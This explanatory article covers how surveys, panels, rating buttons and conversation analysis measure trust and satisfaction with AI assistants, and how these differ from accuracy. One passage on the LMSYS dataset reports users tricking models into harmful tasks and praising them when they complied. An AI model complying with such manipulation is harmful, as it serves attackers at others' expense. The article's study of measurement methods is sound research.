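# Measuring Trust and Satisfaction with AI Assistants through User Surveys

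## What these surveys measure and what they leave out

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, that answers written or spoken requests in ordinary language. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, companies, polling organisations, consumer groups and academics have surveyed people about whether they trust these programs and are satisfied with them. Other researchers run accuracy audits, in which they ask the assistants set questions and judges mark the answers against a fixed standard. Surveys and audits measure different things, although they often appear side by side in the news as if they were two measures of the same thing. The difference matters most to somebody who wants to know whether users are getting good help.

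AI assistants have a very large number of users, but the published totals are less exact than they look. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (Rocha, 2026). OpenAI's Japanese summary of the same event, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), gives the same total without a period. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 1 billion users for its Gemini app. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives no period for that figure, while *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives it as a monthly count. The two companies are therefore using different reference periods, meaning the length of time that a count or a survey question covers, such as the past week. Someone who opens an assistant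 once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four.

A "user" is not always one person. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study of ChatGPT by researchers from OpenAI and several academic institutions. The researchers counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

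Polls avoid the double counting but have other problems. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Three months later, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a report from Elon University, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind these assistants) in the past week. The Elon figure should be the lower one, since it covers only a week's use. The gap is 16 points, as large as Pew's increase over two years, so three months of growth is unlikely to explain it. More likely, the two polls reached different people, or respondents understood "large language model" and "chatbot" differently.

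### One tax question

Marta, a hypothetical user, is a self-employed illustrator who bought a $1,500 laptop. She works on it, and her children play games on it in the evenings. She asks an AI assistant whether she can deduct the price from her taxable income. The assistant confidently tells her that she can deduct all of it and clearly explains which line of the form to fill in. Marta is pleased and files her return accordingly. But the rule where she lives allows her to deduct only the share of the price that matches her work use, which is 60%. She should have deducted $900, so she claimed $600 too much.

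Satisfaction is a user's own judgement of how good an assistant, or one of its answers, has been for them. Marta is highly satisfied, and she has good reason to be. The answer came at once, she understood it, and it saved her an evening of reading the tax office's leaflets. She is the best judge of those things.

Trust is a user's stated willingness to believe or depend on an assistant's answers. If an interviewer called Marta that night and asked how far she would trust the assistant with a question about money, she would probably choose one of the top options. Her satisfaction is a judgment of the help she has already received, whereas her trust concerns future answers. The two usually go together, but a person can enjoy an assistant's help with birthday poems and refuse to believe its answers about medicine.

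Marta's reliance is what she did with the answer, which was to copy the figure onto a legal document without checking it. An observer could have recorded this without asking her anything. If she had checked the rule first, her reliance would have been different even if her stated trust had stayed the same.

An assistant's trustworthiness is how far its answers deserve to be believed. One bad answer isn't enough to judge it. Measuring it would require asking the assistant many questions on the same subject and counting the correct answers, and the result would not depend on any individual user.

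Calibrated trust is higher where the assistant's answers are right and lower where they are wrong. The episode doesn't show whether Marta's trust is calibrated. Finding out would require knowing how much she trusts the assistant on several kinds of question and how often it is right on each.

### Where the distinction comes from

Engineers had to separate these ideas long before chatbots, because pilots and plant operators kept trusting machines too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, collects cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. These failures are usually called misuse (relying on a machine when one shouldn't) and disuse (rejecting useful help).

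Earlier researchers disagreed about what trust is. Some defined it as an expectation, others as a willingness to put oneself at risk, and a few as the risky act itself. Lee and See resolved this with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that somebody or something will help you reach your goal when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust can lead to.

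In Marta's case, the belief might be that the assistant's last few answers were right, the attitude that it can handle her tax, and the intention to use its figure. She then files her return with it. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand. People can also rely on a system they trust very little. With the deadline an hour away and accountants closed, Marta might doubt the answer and file it anyway.

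Lee and See objected to defining trust as an intention or an act. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, so a researcher using such a definition can't tell whether trust or something else caused the behavior. Surveys have trouble separating attitudes from intentions because they collect only statements. The question "would you act on this answer?" measures something between the attitude of trust and the intention to act, and it doesn't record whether the person acts.

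Survey answers about attitudes can even suggest the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation and then recorded how many of its failures they caught. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of the failures, while the others caught 18.7%. This is one condition of one experiment, and a general disposition differs from trust in a particular product, but the result is a reason to doubt that a high trust score proves careless use.

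Lee and See list three sources of trust: performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works, as far as the person understands it) and purpose (why its designers made it). An accuracy audit addresses performance. Someone may distrust an assistant because they dislike its maker or worry about their data, while agreeing that its answers are nearly always correct. So people who distrust an accurate assistant aren't necessarily wrong about its accuracy.

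### Trust that fits the machine

Lee and See plot trust against a machine's actual capability, which they call trustworthiness. The ideal is a diagonal line where the two match, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They call this match calibration, and they add two finer requirements. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

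A survey with a single overall trust question can't distinguish users who know where an assistant is reliable from users who only know its average accuracy. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about filing dates and 55 of 100 about deducting partly private purchases. Marta expects it to be right about 75% of the time on both, while Tomas expects 95% on the first and 55% on the second. Asked about tax questions in general, both would answer "about 75%", which is the assistant's true average, so they would appear equally well calibrated. But Marta wastes time checking correct dates and copies down deductions that are wrong almost half the time, while Tomas does neither.

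Trust is also harder to measure over time because companies replace the model behind an assistant several times a year, often under the same product name. In spring, a user may come to trust a system that no longer exists by autumn.

Later writers have added near-synonyms for trust calibration, such as "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "appropriate reliance", which are all keywords of a systematic review by Mehrotra et al. (2024). These terms share the idea that more trust isn't always better, and practitioners have taken it up. In *The Psychology Of Trust In AI*, a guide for people who design and test software, Yocco tells them not to maximise trust at all costs, and gives the example of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that an AI had made up. Yocco suggests asking users to rate statements such as "I am confident in the AI's output" from 1 to 7, and also tracking behaviour,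 including how often they correct the output, check it elsewhere or stop using the feature. Yocco notes that checking is hard to interpret, because it can mean that users have no faith in the product or that they have learned when to be careful.

### Three places to ask

People may be asked about their trust in AI assistants, or their satisfaction with them, in three settings. The first is a national poll, such as Pew's, which samples the whole adult population, including people who have never used an assistant. The second is a survey meant only for people who have used one. Rainie and Anderson describe theirs as a survey of adult users, though they also give figures for all US adults. The third is the product itself, where a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button appears under the answer.

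Where a survey is conducted determines its base, the group of respondents its percentages describe. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that three in ten US adults in Pew's February poll said chatbots help their productivity. Half of US adults don't use chatbots, so if only users gave that answer, about six in ten users did. A headline could accurately report either figure.

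Researchers who want different information from users and non-users rely on branching, which sends respondents to different questions depending on their earlier answers. Gottfried and colleagues, for example, asked only people who avoid chatbots why they do so. Multi-select lists are also common. They let respondents tick every option that applies, such as "work", "tax" and "recipes" under "What do you use it for?"

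The rating button inside an AI assistant lets users judge a single answer just after reading it. But they rate the answer before most of its effects are known, and users who don't press the button leave no rating. Companies can fill some of that gap with software that estimates from a conversation how satisfied the user was. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used both methods. In a passage quoted by National Review, the study reports that "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice, got higher quality ratings than other messages on both measures.

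Higher ratings for answers than for documents or code may mean that ChatGPT is better at answering questions. Another possible reason is that users can't easily spot wrong answers. A person who asks for a cover letter can see whether it is any good, but a person who asks about a tax rule usually doesn't know the rule and may rate a wrong answer highly. Ratings alone can't separate the two explanations.

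### Being well served

Whether Marta was well served depends on whether the answer was right, fitted her need, was something she could use, and led to no harm.

Audits are strongest on accuracy. An auditor with the tax code can mark the laptop answer wrong in a minute, whatever Marta felt about it. Surveys pick up only the errors that people notice, or think they notice. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they meet inaccurate information at least sometimes. This figure is useful, but it isn't an error rate. Marta, with $600 too much on her form, would report no problem, and someone else will call a correct story inaccurate because it is unwelcome. If the figure rises next year, the assistants may have become less accurate, or their readers may have become better at noticing errors.

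Fit is harder for everyone to judge. Marta can say whether she got what she wanted, but she can't report what she left out. She never mentioned the children's games, which a decent accountant would have asked about. An auditor can test this well by leaving that detail out of a question and seeing whether the assistant asks for it, but the auditor has to guess which details real people forget.

Marta can judge better than any expert whether she could use the answer. An expert can rate the instructions as clear, but only the person filling in the form knows whether they were clear to her.

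Both methods miss most harm. At a tax rate of 25%, Marta's error leaves $150 unpaid. If the tax office writes to her in eighteen months, a survey next week will miss the harm, and a survey in two years will catch it only if she remembers where the figure came from. If the office never writes, the loss falls on other taxpayers, and no pollster will think to ask them about an assistant they didn't use. The auditor doesn't see the harm either, because nobody files the auditor's form. Surveys do pick up harms that people can see in themselves, unlike a wrong number on a form that nobody has queried. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on these systems for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated.

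Surveys also leave out what Marta would have done without the assistant. Perhaps she would have paid an accountant $300 to save $150, or guessed and got a worse answer. Rainie and Anderson report that users credit the bots with better advice than they might have had from family or friends, but the users never had those conversations. To test the claim, a researcher would have to send some people with the same tax problem to an assistant and others to whatever they would normally use, then check all the forms.

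## Choosing whom to ask

A researcher could learn Marta's opinion of her tax answer in several ways. Pew could write to her at home. She could join a website that pays people to take surveys, or follow a survey link on a forum about AI. The company behind the assistant could ask her on screen, or guess her opinion from what she typed. Each method reaches different people, and the choice of method can change a satisfaction score by ten points or more even if the assistant stays the same.

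### A panel recruited at random

A probability panel is a standing group of survey respondents recruited at random from the population. Pew's panel, the American Trends Panel, supplied the 5,119 US adults for its February 2026 poll. As Gottfried and colleagues explain, Pew draws households at random from the US Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails each one a letter and an incentive. It invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next, so that the person most eager to take part can't simply volunteer. Members answer surveys online or by phone.

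Pew loses most people before the poll itself. Only 12% of those it approached answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active members in February. Of the members Pew selected for this poll, 87% took it. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, but a reader who sees only the 87% will think that nearly everyone Pew wanted took part.

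Pew partly corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the population. Suppose graduates make up 50% of respondents but 35% of adults. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. If 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates use chatbots, the raw result is 55% and the weighted result is 50.5%. Pew does this for many traits at once, including age, education, race, region, party and how often people use the internet. In February, 51% of its raw sample used chatbots, and weighting lowered this to 49%.

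Weighting can only balance the traits on Pew's list, which doesn't include attitudes to technology. People who distrust technology companies may also throw away mailed survey invitations. If they are rarer in the panel than in the country, but similar to other people in age, education and the other listed traits, weighting won't correct the shortfall.

The margin of error covers only the error that comes from drawing a sample by chance. A random sample's result will fall within this margin of the true figure 95 times in 100. For a share near 50%, the margin in percentage points is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, which gives 1.4 points for 5,119 people. Pew reports 1.6 because it gives some answers more weight than others, which makes the sample only as precise as an unweighted one of about 3,750.

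Any figure about chatbot users rests on the 2,605 respondents who use chatbots, and its margin of error is 2.2 points. The margin is wider for users of a single assistant, partly because Pew Research Center split its sample for some questions. *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the full list of questions and results, shows that Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT, a random half of the sample about Claude, Copilot and Character.ai, and the other half about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. Pew publishes no margins for users of single assistants, but scaling up the 2.2 points gives a rough idea.

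| Assistant | US adults who use it | Users in the sample (approx.) | Margin for a question put to them (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 2,250 | ±2.4 points |
| Gemini | 24% | 615 | ±4.5 points |
| Copilot | 17% | 435 | ±5.4 points |
| Meta AI | 14% | 360 | ±5.9 points |
| Grok | 8% | 205 | ±7.8 points |
| Claude | 6% | 155 | ±9 points |
| Character.ai | 3% | 75 | ±13 points |

Suppose such a poll found that 70% of Claude's users and 62% of Gemini's were satisfied. The margin of error for the difference is about 10 points, so the 8-point gap could be due to chance. Ranking seven assistants by satisfaction would require a far larger random sample than Pew's, or several polls combined.

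### People who sign themselves up

Recruiting by post is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an opt-in panel, a standing group of respondents who signed up, usually for pay. Because these people weren't chosen at random, the reasoning behind the margin of error doesn't apply to them.

Researchers try to make such a sample resemble the population by setting quotas, which are targets for how many people of each age, sex or country to accept. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, set no demographic quotas when they surveyed 2,500 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada on Prolific, an opt-in platform, in July 2026. British people are about a third of Prolific's active members in those countries but made up 71% of respondents, partly because the survey went live in the morning, British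 time.

A quota for country would have fixed that. But a quota controls only the trait it covers, and people who answer online questionnaires for money differ from their neighbours in other ways. In a follow-up survey of 500 of the same respondents, 63% used ChatGPT at least once a week, while in Pew's poll only 49% of adults used any chatbot. Some of the gap must come from the different countries and months, but a Prolific sample with perfect quotas for age and sex would probably still contain too many experienced users.

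Payment also attracts careless answers, since clicking at random earns as much as reading the questions. It also attracts people who lie to qualify for the survey, which is especially harmful when the survey is about a rarely used product. If 60 of 1,000 panel members use Claude and just 3% of the other 940 pretend to, the survey will have 88 "Claude users", and 28 of them, almost a third, will be rating something they have never used. A researcher can catch some of them by asking about an assistant that doesn't exist. Pew checks its panel for satisficing, which means giving a good enough answer instead of the most accurate one. In February it removed seven people after looking for members who skipped very many questions or always picked the first or last option.

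A newer concern is that respondents may have a chatbot answer the questions, so their answers may not reflect their own trust in chatbots. Earlier estimates of how often this happens on research platforms ranged from 0% to 35% and typically came from single studies. Sehgal and colleagues examined the behaviour directly. They collected usable chat histories and records of completed Prolific studies from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, then used an AI model to find cases in which ChatGPT had supplied all or part of an answer during a study. One of the researchers labelled 100 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

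People had used ChatGPT for 7,100 of the 712,930 submissions, or 1%. Of the 408 people, 68% had used it at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases. At a 1% rate, a trust survey of 1,000 people would contain about ten affected answers, which could change a percentage by one point at most. False claims about which assistants people use could easily distort the results more.

The format of a trust survey doesn't protect it from AI-generated answers, though. In 55% of the affected submissions, ChatGPT had supplied an attitude, preference, evaluation or other subjective answer. About half involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't check because it screens only open-ended questions. Of the submissions that had been decided, 60 had instructions that clearly banned AI, and researchers had paid for all of them.

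The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. People who regularly let ChatGPT fill in paid surveys have good reason not to share their chat histories, and 76.5% of the 408 participants also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't see. But people who use ChatGPT every week have more opportunity to cheat with it than Prolific's members as a whole. The 408 had also completed an average of around 1,750 studies each, so pollsters shouldn't assume they are getting fresh opinions from typical members of the public.

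### Enthusiasts

Posting a survey link on a forum or in a newsletter about AI is free and quickly reaches people who use less common tools. Nearly everybody on a forum about Claude uses it, compared with about one in seventeen adults overall.

People who join such forums use assistants a lot and presumably like them. By comparison, 49% of the chatbot users Pew surveyed use one at least once a day, while 31% do so less than several times a week. Only 36% enjoy using chatbots "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and 25% enjoy it "not too much" or "not at all". Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of daily users and 60% of everybody else are satisfied. Overall satisfaction would be 75% among Pew's mix of users. On a forum where nine in ten members are daily users, it would be 87%, even though the assistant and each group's opinions are the same.

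Weighting could correct this only if the forum had enough occasional users and they resembled occasional users elsewhere. That seems unlikely, because someone who uses an assistant once a month but reads a forum about it is unusual among once-a-month users.

Enthusiasts may also be satisfied by different things. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where visitors compare language models, so many of its users are testing the models rather than trying to get something done. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats, and it is closer to everyday use. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were on average better written than other requests. In LMSYS they were worse, and many came from people who were trying to trick the model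 into harmful tasks and praised it when it complied. A satisfaction score from these testers would partly measure how easily the model can be tricked.

### Asking inside the assistant

Instead of recruiting a panel, a company can survey people while they use its product. Everyone who sees the question is a user, but few respond. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of records from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

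Such a small share would be harmless if the people who pressed the button were typical, but nobody knows whether they are. If 150 of the 200 ratings were positive, the company could say that 75% of ratings were good, but not that 75% of answers were, because it has no ratings for the other 99.4%. Developers also use ratings like these to train models, but ratings that help with training can still be a poor estimate of user satisfaction.

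A pop-up survey lets a company choose whom to ask and ask several questions. The most informative public example is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, who wanted to know whether people treat ChatGPT more as a tool or as a companion. In mid-November 2024 they offered a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions to two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. The heavy users had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in that mode on at least one day. The ordinary users were a random sample of everyone who used it.

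In ten of the questions, people rated how far they agreed with a statement. One of these was close to a trust question, about whether they felt they could rely on ChatGPT for useful or knowledge-seeking tasks. The researchers received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from ordinary users and 1,743 from heavy users. The two groups mostly gave similar answers, though ordinary users reported slightly more reliance on ChatGPT for knowledge and heavy users were slightly more likely to call it a friend.

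It is harder to say whom the 4,076 respondents represent. Phang and colleagues don't report how many people saw the pop-up, so readers can't calculate a response rate. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Even the "ordinary" group leaves out everyone who only typed. The pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices, so people who talked to ChatGPT on a phone and never opened the site couldn't take part. Like every survey inside a product, it also missed people who had already stopped using the product.

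In return, the researchers could link what people said to what they did, which Pew can't do. They matched heavy users' answers to their voice conversations through an internal identifier, and software labelled the conversations for signs of emotion without anybody reading them. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed more of these signs, such as affection and requests for support. But the comparison covered only about 400 people, because it included only users who had finished the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

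The same team also ran a month-long experiment with participants from CloudResearch, another recruitment platform, who were offered $100 each for completing it. Of the 2,539 people who started, 981 finished. Nearly 70% of the finishers had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so the experiment included people the pop-up could not have reached. But a survey at the end can't include anyone who dropped out because they disliked the product.

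### Reading satisfaction from conversations

The remaining option is to ask nobody and infer satisfaction from what users write next. The 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT did this with about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. An AI model labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. The ratio of good to bad interactions rose from about three in late 2024 to more than four by July 2025. It was above seven for small talk, role play and personal reflection, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for images and other media.

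The overall rise could come from improvements to ChatGPT or from people using it more for the kinds of conversation that score well. The sample leaves out users who opted out of training on their messages, users who said they were under 18, and deleted conversations. The researchers kept the wording of their instructions to the model private, so outsiders can't tell how clear a sign of approval had to be to count as good.

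A similar method gave Nam and colleagues the opposite result. The software classified about 7% of the Google developers' messages as negative, 1% as positive and 75% as neutral. The rest were opening messages, which had no earlier answer to react to. So ChatGPT's users had at least four good interactions for every bad one, while Google's developers sent about seven negative messages for every positive one. These ratios are a poor basis for comparing the quality of the two assistants, because Google's users were programmers at work, whose code either runs or doesn't, and the software measured the mood of a message rather than satisfaction with an answer. Nam and colleagues also point out that a complaint often helps a user get a better answer, while praise usually doesn't.

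Two of the researchers checked the software's labels by reading 50 randomly chosen messages from each category, in context, and settling their disagreements by discussion. The software's label matched theirs in 75% of cases: 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. The neutral figure is a problem because, if a quarter of all the messages with a neutral label really carried some mood, the software would have missed it in about 19 of every 100 messages, more than twice the 8 in which it found any.

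Other checks have produced very different results. Liu and colleagues labelled the user messages in 109 conversations as praise, complaint or neither, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the same label as they did only 55% of the time. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that reviewers agreed with a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. The study did not ask the users themselves, and its reviewers treated thanks as a sign of satisfaction and words such as "no" and "not" as signs of dissatisfaction. If the model follows the same cues, it will agree with the reviewers about a polite user even when both are wrong.

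How researchers use the model also matters. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), when a model judged overall satisfaction directly, its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with human judgements, even after adjustment for each judge. Its predictions were much better when it first answered narrower questions about the conversation. *BoRP* (2026) proposes predicting satisfaction from a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this method's agreement with human labels was 0.80, against 0.73 for a leading general-purpose model. Both approaches improve agreement with people who judge conversations, but those people's judgements may differ from what the user thought.

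Suppose Marta and Tomas both get the wrong answer about the laptop. Marta types "Thanks, that's a huge help!" and claims $600 too much on her tax return. Tomas types "No, that's not right, my kids use it too" and gets the right deduction. A labelling system that relies on cues like these would mark Marta's interaction as good and Tomas's as bad. Users who thank the assistant out of habit will also raise its score, whatever they think of the answer.

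Users who never reply to the first answer are missing from this data. About a third of the conversations in the Google study had only one message from the user, so there was no reaction to label. The share was 71% in Zhang and colleagues' collection of coding conversations, and they drew their sample from the rest. The record doesn't show which of these people left because the first answer solved their problem and which left because it was useless.

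Conversation length doesn't show whether a user is satisfied either, since a long session may mean that the user is absorbed or confused. At Google, conversations with a negative mood averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Counting messages rather than conversations therefore gives unhappy users extra weight. A developer's average labelled mood in one month was only weakly correlated (0.15) with whether they came back the next month.

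### Which population each method can speak for

Only a randomly recruited panel can support claims about a whole country, although an opt-in panel also includes people who have never used an assistant. Feedback requests inside the product reach only users. They can collect opinions about particular answers, which a national poll can't easily do, but the results describe only the users who responded.

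| Method | Whom the results can describe | Who is missing or too rare |
|---|---|---|
| Probability panel | All adults, and users of chatbots as a group | Enough users of the smaller assistants; people who ignore invitations |
| Opt-in panel | Members of the panel, and the wider public only as far as quotas and weights make them alike | People who don't answer surveys for money |
| Enthusiast community | That community | Occasional and reluctant users |
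| Thumbs buttons | The few users who press them | Nearly everyone else |
| Pop-up survey | Users who saw it and chose to answer | Former users, and anyone on a device or feature that it didn't cover |
| Inference from conversations | Users who wrote another message | Users who left after one answer; people who opted out |

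## Routing respondents through the questionnaire

Branching spares respondents questions they can't answer, such as how good an assistant is when they have never used it. But it also determines whose opinions each percentage reflects, which readers can't tell from the percentages alone.

### Marta's path through a Pew poll

Pew Research Center publishes its questionnaires with the instructions to the survey software included, so anyone can follow a respondent's route through the February 2026 poll. A respondent taking it online answers some general questions about AI and one about their work. Pew then asks a filter question, whether they ever use an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and the answer determines what they see next.

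Marta clicks "Yes, I do". The next question, on how often she uses chatbots, carries the note "ASK IF USES AI CHATBOTS (CHATUSEMOD=1)". CHATUSEMOD is Pew's label for the filter question and 1 is the code for yes, so the software shows the question only to people who answered yes. The same note appears above items on how confident she feels with chatbots, how much she enjoys them, what she uses them for, and whether they help or hurt things such as her creativity and happiness. She sees one item, about tasks at work, only because she also said earlier that she works for pay. Her yes leads to 17 more items in all.

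Someone who tried ChatGPT a few times in 2024 and stopped after it made up a bus timetable would click "No, I do not" in Pew's survey. She would then get six items instead of the questions for chatbot users. Pew asks how likely she is to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and how far each of five possible reasons explains why she doesn't use one now.

Both women also see a list of named assistants. Pew randomly splits respondents into two halves and includes Claude on one half's list and Gemini on the other's. Nobody answers about both, so Pew can't count the people who use the two together. But because the split is random, each half still represents all adults. Groups formed from people's own answers don't, since users and non-users differ in many ways, including what they think of AI.

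The wording of the filter question matters too. In the same poll, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% said they use chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read AI-written answers but, like Ruth, were routed as people who don't use chatbots.

In the published part of the questionnaire, the only question about trusting what chatbots say goes to non-users like Ruth. Pew Research Center found that 45% of the 2,502 non-users called distrust of chatbots' accuracy a major reason for not using them, and another 30% called it a minor one. Marta, who copied a wrong figure onto her tax return because she believed a chatbot, never gets the question. The 45% make up about 23% of all adults, but a headline saying that 23% of Americans distrust chatbots would assume that no user does.

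Filters can also follow one another. For *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a June poll on AI and health, Pew Research Center first asked 3,488 adults the same filter question. The 1,919 who said yes then answered eight yes-or-no items about using chatbots for health, such as to work out what is causing symptoms or to understand lab results. Only the 1,306 who said yes to at least one of these rated how helpful the information was. Of them, 12% found it extremely helpful, 34% very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful.

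That adds up to 94%, and Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) correctly attributes it to "chatbot health users". But Pew had already routed away anyone who asked a chatbot about a rash last year, got a useless answer and stopped asking. People rarely keep looking up health information they find useless, so a high score was likely whatever the quality of the answers.

### Shares of users and shares of adults

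In September 2025 the research firm Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults online for the consumer organisation Which?, aiming for a nationally representative sample. According to Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, 51% of them used AI tools in their personal lives to search for products, services and advice. Only those 2,092 users said how far they trusted the results in general: 47% trusted them to a great or reasonable extent, 35% to some extent, and 15% had little or no trust.

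Multiplying 51% by 47% gives 24%, the share of all UK adults who use AI search and trust it to at least a reasonable extent. The other 76% aren't all sceptics, since they include the 49% of adults who weren't asked about trust, as well as the roughly 27% who use AI search but trust it less or aren't sure. Some of those who weren't asked surely avoid these tools out of distrust, as one non-user told Which?, but they can't be counted from the survey.

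The base can also be limited to frequent users. Among people who used AI search daily or a few times a week, 64% trusted it to a great or reasonable extent, compared with 31% of less frequent users. The same survey can therefore give a trust figure of 24%, 47% or 64%, depending on whom the writer counts.

Which? printed the base under every chart, but The Independent's *AI tools are making 'repeated factual errors', major new research warns* left it out. The article said that Which? had surveyed 4,189 adults and then that "around half of respondents" trusted AI search to a great or reasonable extent. That implies about 2,100 people, but the real number was about 980, so the article made trust look twice as common as it was.

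Pollsters can prevent some confusion about who a percentage describes by adding a note. Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 2,021 US adults in March for the research organisation Epoch AI, states at the top of its results that percentages refer to all respondents unless labelled otherwise, and that the sizes it gives for smaller bases are unweighted. Using unweighted counts to convert a percentage of users into a percentage of all adults can give the wrong result. In Pew's June poll, 1,919 of 3,488 respondents (55%) used chatbots, but the weighted share was 51%. Multiplying the percentage of users by the published 51% is therefore more accurate than using the counts.

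The base also affects comparisons between assistants. In YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), the accuracy score is the percentage of people who think an assistant gives accurate information minus the percentage who think it gives inaccurate information. Among all UK users of AI, Claude scored 1.9 and ChatGPT 7.3. But only 36.6% of those users had heard of Claude, and the rest could not raise or lower its score. Among those who had heard of it, Claude scored 5.2. The same adjustment would raise ChatGPT's score only to about 7.9, because 92.7% had heard of it. The gap shrinks from 5.4 points to 2.7, so half of the original gap came from the difference in how many people had heard of each assistant.

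### People who gave up

A satisfaction survey needs opinions like Ruth's, because she tried ChatGPT and it failed her. Most surveys of users never collect such opinions. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant and 700 are satisfied. If 200 of the dissatisfied people leave, a survey of current users will show 87.5% satisfaction (700 of 800) instead of 70%, because those 200 are no longer counted.

YouGov's British data suggest how large the effect can be. *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms* reports that 47% of adults had used generative AI in the past three months and another 12% had used it before then, so about one in five people who had ever used it had lapsed. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that, in YouGov data from March to July 2026, ChatGPT's net satisfaction score was 63.7 points higher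 among current users than among former ones. The gap was about 62 points for DeepSeek and Grok, and Grok's score among former users was −4.7.

Leaving former users out raises the result by their share of everyone who has ever used the assistant, multiplied by the gap between current and former users. If a fifth of the people who had ever used ChatGPT had stopped, the increase would be about 13 points. This estimate is rough because the one-in-five figure is for generative AI as a whole, and the share for a single assistant may be higher or lower.

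Many former users are rating an old product. Someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2024, for example, is judging a version that OpenAI has since replaced several times. People also leave for reasons other than disappointment, such as a new job or the price. Showing current and former users' ratings side by side is therefore more informative than averaging them.

A small change in the filter question can change how lapsed users are routed. In 2024 Pew asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. Someone who had tried a chatbot and stopped would be a user in the earlier poll and a non-user in the later one. The rise from 33% to 49% between those polls therefore probably understates the growth in current use, because the first figure includes lapsed users. Another change may overstate the growth. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of AI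 chatbots, which left out 28% of adults, and a few of those may have used one without knowing the term.

### Learning to say no

Branching can also distort the answers to the filter questions themselves. Suppose an interviewer asks Marta whether she uses ChatGPT, follows her yes with 20 questions about it, and then asks whether she uses Gemini. She now knows that a yes leads to more questions, so if she uses Gemini only occasionally and is in a hurry, she may well say no.

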